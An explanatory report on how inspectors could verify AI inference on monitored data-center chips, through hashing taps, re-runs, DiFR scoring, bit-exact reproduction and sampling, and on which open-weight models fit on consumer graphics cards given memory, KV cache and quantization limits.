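# Consumer hardware, inference speed and the limits of verifying AI through data-center chips

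## What it means to verify AI inference through chips

In chip-based verification, an inspector monitors or measures the chips that an AI developer or operator uses, to work out what they are doing and whether it complies with a rule on AI. Early proposals focused on training, the long computation that produces an AI model. Newer ones extend the idea to inference, which means running the finished model to produce output. Inference is harder to verify this way because it can take far fewer chips than training. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips in large data centers, but some models run on the graphics card of a home computer, which checks on data-center chips do not directly cover.

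### Models, weights and tokens

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and then anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

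The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the machine reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer token by token, fetching weights from memory again for each one. It also stores a record of the text so far, called the KV cache, which takes up memory alongside the weights and grows with the text.

"Speed" here can mean either per-user speed or throughput. Per-user speed is the number of tokens per second that a single user or agent (a program that uses the model to work through a task in many steps) receives. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that the machine produces for all its users together. The two differ because a machine can process many requests as one batch. It fetches the weights once and applies them to every request in the batch, so serving a hundred users takes much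 less than a hundred times as long as serving one.

Developers can also make a large model easier to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but lowers quality somewhat. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights, called the active parameters, for each token, so the machine reads less data per token but still has to store the whole file.

### Data-center chips and gaming cards

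A data-center chip is an AI processor for servers, such as NVIDIA's H100 or its newer GB200. Consumer hardware means the gaming cards, desktops and laptops on sale to the public. AI chips were developed from graphics chips, and both do the same kind of arithmetic. For inference, data-center and consumer hardware differ mainly in memory and the links between chips.

NVIDIA's top gaming card has 32 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* lists its memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second, as up to 1.8 terabytes. For comparison, NVIDIA sells a rack of 72 chips from its GB200 generation that the company says acts as one massive processor.

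| | RTX 5090 gaming card | One chip in a GB200 rack | Whole rack of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 186 GB | 13.4 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Fast links to other chips (NVLink) | none | 1.8 TB/s | 130 TB/s |

A single chip in the rack has a moderate lead over the gaming card, with about six times the memory and a little over four times the bandwidth, but the whole rack has some 400 times the card's memory. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between chips, lets the rack work as a whole. NVIDIA rates it at 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen 5, the ordinary connection that a gaming card uses. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a profile of the rack, this matters for large mixture-of-experts models because an operator can spread the parts of the model over dozens of chips without sending data through slower networks. Seventy-two gaming cards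 would have 2.3 TB of memory in total, but it would be split into 72 separate pieces with slow connections between them.

Data-center chips and consumer graphics cards also differ in price and in who buys them. NVIDIA's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 but now costs at least $5,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* attributes the increase to AI companies' demand for components, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months. A determined individual can still afford an RTX 5090, but data-center chips mostly go to a few very large customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft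 and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### Why governance proposals target chips

An AI system depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and a regulator could in principle try to control any of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that computing power is the most promising target because data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects. A government can restrict who gets chips, and large collections of them need conspicuous buildings. Chips are also countable, so an inspector can read the unique identifiers in a data center and compare them with a list, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes.

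Verification is also easier because few firms make AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms supply most of their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. The main exception is China's Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

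The usual unit for counting different types of chips is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed as the hardware being counted. Epoch AI uses each chip's best 8-bit speed for the conversion and warns that the unit does not perfectly reflect real performance. The distortion can be large for inference, because memory and links matter as much as arithmetic. According to a data insight listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for inference by agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

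The fact that AI chips can be counted also doesn't mean that they have been. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls assume an ability to verify who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide neither. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, a range wide enough to show how uncertain the count is.

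The case for verifying AI through chips applies only partly to gaming cards. TSMC also fabricates the RTX 5090's processor, so production of that card is about as concentrated as production of the H100. But ownership of gaming cards is less concentrated, and a single card can run in a bedroom instead of a conspicuous building.

### From training to inference

Existing rules still focus mainly on training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs). A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews these thresholds and the UK's emerging code, and finds that none of them addresses inference.

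Rules on training are no longer enough, most obviously because models can be copied. These rules apply before a model exists. Once someone has published or stolen the weights, every copy can run without further training, so the rules can't restrict it. A model also helps or harms people far more by being used than by being stored.

Another reason is that inference can partly replace training. A developer can let a model reason at greater length, or sample many answers and keep the best. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass takes perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if the developer makes up the difference at inference. A model below a training threshold might therefore become as powerful as one above it, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The substitution is limited, because the essay also expects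 that a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual inference could not make good use of most of it, though it adds that laboratories are quickly finding better ways to use it.

Inference has also become a large part of what the chips do. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity for inference in 2025 and the other half for research and training. In 2024, research and training had the larger share.

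All this makes inference worth verifying, but not easy to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how an agreement could ban certain kinds of AI research, notes that violators would want to use monitored clusters for large-scale training because most of the computing power is there. They would not have the same reason to use those clusters for inference. The paper suggests running automatic classifiers on everything that models read and write to catch banned research, but acknowledges that this would cover only monitored chips. Since inference needs relatively few chips, the check would give high confidence only if virtually all the relevant clusters were monitored.

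### The three tasks of a chip regime

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how agreements on AI could be enforced, helps clarify what "virtually all" requires. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They propose that an agreement set a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. A regime then has three tasks.

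1. Stop monitored chips from breaking the rule. A monitored chip is one that its owner has declared and that inspectors can check. The methods range from cameras and power meters to mechanisms inside the chip.
2. Stop new chips from going unmonitored. This means following each chip from the factory to a monitored facility.
3. Find hidden chips. These are chips that already existed when the agreement began and that their owners did not declare.

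The first task concerns chips that inspectors already know about. The other two are meant to ensure that inspectors know about every chip. If no new chip can escape tracking, they need to search only for older ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two tasks achievable, mainly because each has a crude fallback. Inspectors can cut the power to a facility whose activity they cannot verify, and governments can halt production at the handful of factories involved. Finding hidden chips has no such fallback, and it gets harder as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks like any other building. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus mostly on the first task. They assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles that they say may become limiting sooner, and they do not model how two rival states would check each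 other's enforcement.

They also limit the study to AI accelerators, excluding consumer GPUs (graphics processors) and CPUs (the general-purpose processors in every computer). They leave it to further research whether those chips can also produce violations. The exclusion matters because their argument that the first task stays manageable as thresholds fall depends partly on the regime covering only AI accelerators, and not older or general-purpose chips without built-in security. They expect this limit to become harder to maintain, because as hardware improves and training needs less communication between machines, the same amount of computing fits into smaller facilities and onto consumer GPUs.

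Ansari's survey has nearly the same scope. He uses evidence from commercial providers to rate twenty ways of governing inference, and treats models run on people's own machines as a limit on what those ratings cover.

### Two questions about the gap

How much that boundary matters depends first on whether a given model can run on consumer hardware at all, which is largely a question of memory. It also depends on whether the model runs fast enough there to be useful, and the speed required varies with what the model is for.

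Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model far too big for any gaming card and runs it on a desktop with an unusually large amount of ordinary memory. At 5 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes a little over three minutes, which is tolerable for one patient user. Now suppose a thousand people each want one such answer. If the desktop takes them in turn, it finishes 18 answers an hour, and the last person waits more than two days. Answering everyone within an hour would take 56 such desktops.

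A data-center operator can run the same weights. In an exercise on a possible shortage of computing power, Epoch AI imagined all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, serving a single open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. Operators of such machines get the most out of each chip by serving many users at once, as Tom's Hardware explains in an article on an inference benchmark.

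The desktop in the example therefore passes the first test, but whether it passes the second depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. One desktop barely weakens a rule meant to keep a company from selling a banned model to the public, since a company relying on desktops would need roomfuls of them. But it defeats a rule meant to keep one person from getting one dangerous answer, because that person can wait three minutes.

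## How inference on monitored chips is checked

An inspector enforcing a rule on inference at a data center needs to know which model ran there and what it produced. The operator knows both but has good reasons to keep them secret, because the weights are valuable and the prompts belong to customers. An operator who breaks the rule also has a reason to lie. Verification methods therefore try to let the inspector test the operator's account while seeing very little of the confidential information.

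### One request from start to finish

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a complete check of this kind. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, designed the system for rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development. The paper is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system.

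1. The operator declares its models and records a hash of each one's weights. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
2. A user's request enters a group of monitored machines, and the answer leaves over the same network link. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, hashes everything on that link and sends the inspector only the hashes.
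3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists the request, answer or file that each stretch of hashes belongs to.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the data center.
5. Those computers hash the data again to confirm that it is what the tap recorded. They then run the declared model on the same input and compare the result with the recorded answer.
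6. They also screen the request against the rule, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list and that the answer doesn't serve a banned purpose. Only a short verdict leaves the sealed environment.

The inspector has the hashes before choosing a sample, so the operator can't rewrite records after learning which ones the inspector will check. An operator who can't produce data that matches a hash fails the check.

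If a re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model, or a technical fault may have caused the mismatch. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that violators could blame technical faults if inspectors routinely excused them. The draft calls for an agreed procedure to settle such cases but doesn't supply one.

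Rival states also wouldn't trust each other's computers to do the re-run, so the sealed environment would contain at least three separate clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. It would release a verdict only if the clusters agreed. In each cluster, powerful AI chips would do the re-run without receiving the recorded answer, and a much simpler computer would compare their output with that answer.

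The draft aims for a cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The design also relies on guards and physical inspections to ensure that data can leave the machines only through the tapped link.

### Other sources of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats network taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features inside the chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

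The security features inside chips include secure boot, which restricts the software a chip can start with, and attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. A chip could also keep a log of its work for later analysis. Baker and colleagues expect these features to give the clearest view of what chips do and perhaps, eventually, the smallest margin of error. But both sides would have to trust the chip and everyone who helped make it, and operators might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

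Cankaya thinks that kind of trust is so unlikely between rival states that researchers should largely stop pursuing it for AI chips. The draft cites nuclear arms control, where three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust produced only extremely simple devices. The disagreement matters less inside one country, where a regulator may be willing to trust a domestic chip supplier.

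Chips also contain counters that record how busy they are, which inspectors could use as a meter. But according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the operator controls the hardware that contains the counters. Inspectors would need both a tamper-resistant way to read them and verified monitoring firmware, and neither exists yet.

The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues judge that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

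Even the analog sensor layer relies partly on re-running. Trusted chips repeat some of the declared work to confirm that it is accurate, and the sensors help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the data center did. Verification therefore depends heavily on whether a re-run can give a clear result.

### Why a re-run can give a different answer

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but in practice it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points this out. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the company ran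 one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding. A chip stores numbers with limited precision and rounds as it adds, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a chip could keep only three significant digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101.

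AI chips split long sums into pieces, and the order in which they combine the pieces depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet hours. Usually this makes no visible difference. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues its answer from a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

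An inspector who sees a mismatch must therefore decide whether rounding could explain it. Researchers have proposed doing this either by measuring the size of the differences or by reproducing the rounding exactly.

### Measuring the difference

DiFR, short for divergence from reference, uses the fact that software generates the randomness in a model's output from a starting number called a seed. An inspector with the same seed gets the same random numbers.

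For each possible token *i*, the model produces a raw score ℓ<sub>i</sub>. The software adds a random number g<sub>i</sub> multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T × g<sub>i</sub>

For each position, the inspector computes the same totals and finds the token with the highest one. The DiFR score is that total minus the total of the token in the operator's record. It is zero when the two tokens are the same, small when rounding reversed a near-tie, and often larger when something else caused the mismatch. The inspector caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

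The inspector can have the model read the whole recorded answer in one prefill pass instead of generating it again. Prefill often has three to five times the throughput of decode. The inspector checks each token using the recorded text before it, so a flipped choice between two nearly tied tokens doesn't affect the checks on later tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The operator does no extra computing but must share the seed and the method of picking tokens.

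Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on NVIDIA's A100 and H200 data-center chips. They introduced deliberate deviations, such as quantizing the model to 4 bits, and measured detection with AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen deviant batch of tokens a worse score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives a stricter version of AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. This version counts performance only where fewer than 1% of honest batches raise a false alarm.

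| Deviation from the declared setup | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model quantized to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache quantized to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the limit on false alarms, the AUC for 4-bit quantization after 300 tokens was 0.9993. The test missed the small temperature change because the researchers accepted honest runs from several hardware setups, which widened the range of differences they counted as normal. When the inspector used the same chips and software as the operator, the test detected even that change within a few thousand tokens.

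The quantization result matters most for a rule about which models may run. A compressed copy of the right model is a fairly subtle substitution, and the test detects it within a few hundred tokens. A different model would presumably be easier to detect, although the main experiments didn't include one.

A second version of DiFR compares the model's internal activations instead of its output tokens. It detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens, but the operator has to store a small fingerprint of the activations. It shows that the text passed through the declared model but, unlike the token version, not that the model generated it.

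Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Two had results consistent with the setup they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. The method can therefore detect a difference from the reference, but that difference doesn't prove that a company cheated. The method also requires the model's weights, and the researchers have not tested it with speculative decoding. In that technique, a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject, which often makes inference two to three times faster.

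### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inspectors mostly don't need to tolerate rounding differences, because they can predict them. The order of addition varies with the circumstances, but it is usually fixed once the circumstances are known. An operator would need to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the quantized form used
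- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the system runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

Cankaya tested this with models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, using two common inference programs without modification. When all five conditions stayed the same, repeated runs generally gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models quantized to integers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. The software running them added partial results in whatever order the chip finished them, and that order can't be reproduced from any record. Other software for the same kind of quantization didn't have this problem.

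An inspector may not have the same type of chip, so Cankaya also wrote an emulator that imitates the chip's rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small model, it reproduced calculations from four types of NVIDIA data-center chip. For one of the most complicated parts of the model, it predicted about 71 million intermediate values from an A100 without error. It failed on an H100 with a 100-token prompt, where NVIDIA's software used a proprietary method and 38% of the emulator's values in one step differed from the chip's. These errors disappeared with prompts of 250 tokens or more.

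Exact matching gives a pass-or-fail result and can confirm details that statistical tests miss. When Cankaya compared results from different chip types without the emulator, a change in quantization format was clearly visible but a change in batch size wasn't. An inspector has reason to check batch size because it helps show how much work a machine was doing at once.

The claim that this doesn't slow inference is based on the use of unmodified software, since the paper doesn't benchmark a monitored service against an unmonitored one. The claim is plausible because recording one number per step takes almost no work. The alternative is to make the chips add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines lost about 20% of throughput that way, although DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reports minimal overhead with its own software.

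The evidence so far covers fewer kinds of models and chips than the proposal does. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which Cankaya says include most frontier models, or chips from other manufacturers. A 4-billion-parameter model is also far smaller than the models an international agreement would likely target.

### How many requests to check

An inspector can't re-run everything a large data center does, but random sampling makes that unnecessary for many rules. If a fraction *f* of requests breaks the rule and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are innocent is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore:

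P = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Requests checked | 1% break the rule | 0.1% break the rule | 0.01% break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | 63% |

As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* checks. This number doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so 3,000 checks give practically the same assurance for a million requests as for a billion. This keeps the computing work small. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 typical requests a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters would take the raw computing power of about three server processors, or at least ten times that with the emulator.

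Sampling also makes some very slow methods usable. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Karvonen and colleagues call such proofs impractical, citing an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya assumes that one proof can cover the whole text in a single pass, which takes about 13 minutes on one chip for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028% with 95% confidence.

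The formula assumes that every check is correct. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of the violations it examines, *f* × *d* replaces *f*, so a check that misses half needs about twice as many samples. False alarms can be a bigger problem. Suppose that 0.1% of requests break the rule and an inspector checks 3,000 requests individually, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The sample should contain about three violations, but around thirty compliant requests will also be flagged. The inspector can reduce false alarms by pooling more tokens or setting a stricter threshold, but avoiding them is the clearest advantage of exact reproduction.

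Sampling is also much better at detecting repeated violations than a single one. Cankaya's example fleet handles about 17 billion requests a day. If one of them breaks the rule, a sample of 3,000 has roughly a 1 in 6 million chance of including it. Enforcing a rule against even one person getting one dangerous answer would require screening every request, even on monitored chips.

### What location and power can establish

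A location check tests whether a registered chip is roughly where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A slow reply shows much less, because ordinary network delays could explain it. A successful check can help show that an exported chip hasn't moved to another continent, provided that its signing key is inside that chip, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

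Response times might also show where data is stored inside a data center. A machine can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another machine takes one to two microseconds, so a fast enough answer suggests that the data is stored locally. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

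Power measurement is instead a way to estimate how much computing took place. A meter on the power supply has the advantage that it sits outside the chip and doesn't rely on the operator's software. But the energy needed for one operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the data, so the same energy use can correspond to different amounts of computing.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work a machine could hide from a power reading, as a share of its declared capacity. Using measurements from A100 chips, they found an upper bound of 1.16 in the worst case, meaning the reading could not rule out hidden work slightly greater than the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some types of arithmetic faster than the type used to calculate that capacity. The bound is deliberately cautious, but they also found that work equal to at least 0.41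 of declared capacity could actually be hidden.

The bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work under observed conditions. Power readings are therefore useful mainly when combined with re-running. Even then, 5.9% of a data center with 10,000 chips is the work of 590 chips. That is a serious margin for inference because a violation may need far fewer. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran.

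### Why better checks do not reach other machines

The technical checks described so far start from a chip, a network link or a building that the inspector already knows about. They mainly serve the first of Koopmanschap and Barten's three tasks, keeping monitored chips within the rule. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies can help with the separate job of finding hidden chips. But Baker and colleagues consider all six layers only for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, and deliberately exclude smaller ones.

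Suppose an agreement bans an open-weight model, and every data center complies. Someone who downloaded the weights earlier runs the model at home. No tap copies the traffic, so inspectors have no record of the request and nothing to re-run. In the sampling formula, *f* is the fraction of *recorded* requests that break the rule. Here it is zero, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is zero for any *n*. More accurate tests don't help either, because they only make checks of recorded requests more reliable.

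Public services are a partial exception, because an inspector could examine a company's answers without knowing which chips produced them. The test of five Llama providers, for example, needed only ordinary access to their services. A person who runs a model privately offers no such service, so to learn about that use through hardware, an inspector would have to find the machine or rely on a mechanism built into its graphics card.

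## Whether a model fits on consumer hardware

To run a model at home, a person needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. The amount is a simple sum:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per weight + KV cache + working space

A model's parameters are its weights, so a 32-billion-parameter model has 32 billion numbers to store. Each weight takes 2 bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
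|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | 8 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | 30 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 250 GB |

Real files tend to be slightly larger because they also contain scaling factors that the software uses to turn the shortened numbers back into usable ones. In an analysis of models that run on a single gaming card, Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per weight for 4-bit models and allows about 2 GB of working space for the software that runs them.

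### How the KV cache grows

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. For every token so far, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses again whenever it writes a later token. If "width" means the combined length of the two lists, the size of the cache is:

KV cache = width per layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens

In a model with 64 layers, a width of 13,000 and 1 byte per number, each token adds 13,000 × 64 × 1 = 832,000 bytes of memory, so a text of 8,000 tokens takes 6.7 GB. Epoch AI assumes about 7 GB at that length for a model shaped like Meta's Llama.

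Developers have found ways to store much less. Many models use the same keys and values in several parallel parts of a layer, which might cut the width in this example from 13,000 to 2,000. Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter open-weight model, stores a compressed version of them, and Epoch AI calculates that its cache takes 280 MB for 8,000 tokens.

| Design | 8,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
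|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, width 13,000 | 6.7 GB | 16.6 GB | 106 GB |
| Example model, width 2,000 | 1.0 GB | 2.6 GB | 16.4 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.3 GB | 0.7 GB | 4.5 GB |

The cache's size therefore depends more on the model's design than on its number of parameters. It also grows with the number of simultaneous users, since each request needs its own cache.

Long texts are common. Epoch AI uses inputs of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens to represent work by agents, and notes that the answers of some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, which all go into the cache.

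### Three worked cases

A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 17 GB for its weights, including the scaling factors. With the wide cache at 8,000 tokens and 2 GB of working space, the total is about 26 GB, which fits on a 32 GB gaming card. At 20,000 tokens the total is 36 GB, which does not fit. After the weights and working space, the card has about 13 GB left, enough for about 15,000 tokens with the wide cache or 100,000 with the narrow one.

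Epoch AI estimates that an RTX 5090 can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters, assuming 4-bit weights and 8,000 tokens of context. Its estimate for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, is about 27 billion. Epoch AI acknowledges that these estimates are somewhat high for long texts.

At the other extreme, the weights of Kimi K2.6 take 500 GB at 4 bits. Sixteen RTX 5090s, with 512 GB between them, could just hold the weights, but they would cost about $75,000 at August 2026 prices. NVIDIA rates each card at 575 watts, so together they could draw 9.2 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary household socket supplies. A single desktop with 512 GB of memory is much more practical.

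A mixture-of-experts model between these two might have 120 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. The machine has to store all 120 billion, which takes about 65 GB at 4 bits, plus perhaps 3 GB for a narrow cache and working space. That is too much for one gaming card, but it fits easily in a desktop with 128 GB of memory.

A model can need more memory than the size of its weights suggests. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study of language models answering questions from patient records, Llama-3.1-70B needed 148.2 GB at 16 bits and 53.6 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version used 36% of the original memory, rather than the 25% that the number of bits alone would imply. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model, memory use fell from 61.8 GB to 20.5 GB, or 33% of the original. A machine with only enough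 memory for the weights will probably be too small.

### What quantization costs in quality

Models usually lose little accuracy at 8 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) tested several quantization methods and found that 8-bit models mostly stayed within 2.5% of the accuracy of the full-precision originals. Results at 4 bits varied more with the method and the task. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found typical losses of 1–4% at both precisions, with some large exceptions. Llama-2-7B at 4 bits lost 14% on a test about toxic language, and Phi-2, a small model, at 8 bits lost 17% on a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

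In the Finnish study, Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, while Qwen3-30B-A3B fell only from 95.1% to 94.1%. But the 8-bit version of the same Llama model scored just 65.1%, and another model based on Llama fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. More bits should preserve more of the original model, so the number of bits can't explain these failures. The study attributes the variation to the model's design and the quantization method. A user who downloads a quantized model therefore can't infer its quality from the number of bits alone.

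The losses can be severe below 4 bits. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared very small models at 2, 3 and 4 bits on eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The table gives their average scores in percent. Random guessing would score about 35%.

| Parameters | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.1 | 43.5 | 47.5 |
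| 350 million | 42.5 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| 600 million | 42.5 | 52.7 | 57.9 |
| 1 billion | 41.6 | 55.5 | 61.2 |

The billion-parameter model at 2 bits did worse than a model one-eighth its size at 4 bits, even though the larger model's weights took four times as much memory. For models this small, a user short of memory would do better with a smaller model at 4 bits than a larger one at 2 bits.

*Towards Green AI* found that larger models, such as Llama 2 7B, tolerated 4-bit quantization better than smaller ones, probably because they contain more redundancy. Researchers are also improving quantization methods. *D²Quant* (2026) presents a 2-bit technique that left Qwen-3-32B clearly better at predicting ordinary text than other 2-bit methods did, though this doesn't show that the quantized model matched the original.

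Four bits is a reasonable default for estimating what fits, though it brings some loss of quality and an occasional bad failure. The largest model in the results above has 70 billion parameters, so applying them to a trillion-parameter model is partly guesswork. If anything, the trend with size suggests that a larger model would lose less quality.

### Distilling a large model into a small one

Another way to save memory is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, usually on text that the large one generated. DeepSeek did this with its R1 reasoning model, producing smaller versions based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

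In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, released four months later, scored 62%. Its weights took no more memory than Qwen's, although a reasoning model's longer answers need a larger cache.

Unlike quantization, distillation requires a training run, and the developer has to generate the training text first. If that work takes place in a monitored data center, inspectors have some chance of noticing it, but only until the developer releases the small model.

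Distillation also partly weakens the protection that secret weights provide. A developer with ordinary paid access to a closed model can collect its answers and train a smaller model on them. This copies some of the closed model's abilities, but not its weights.

### Using memory outside the graphics card

In an ordinary gaming PC, the graphics card has its own fast memory, and the main processor uses a larger, slower system memory. When a model is too big for the card's memory, the software can keep part of it in system memory, which is called offloading.

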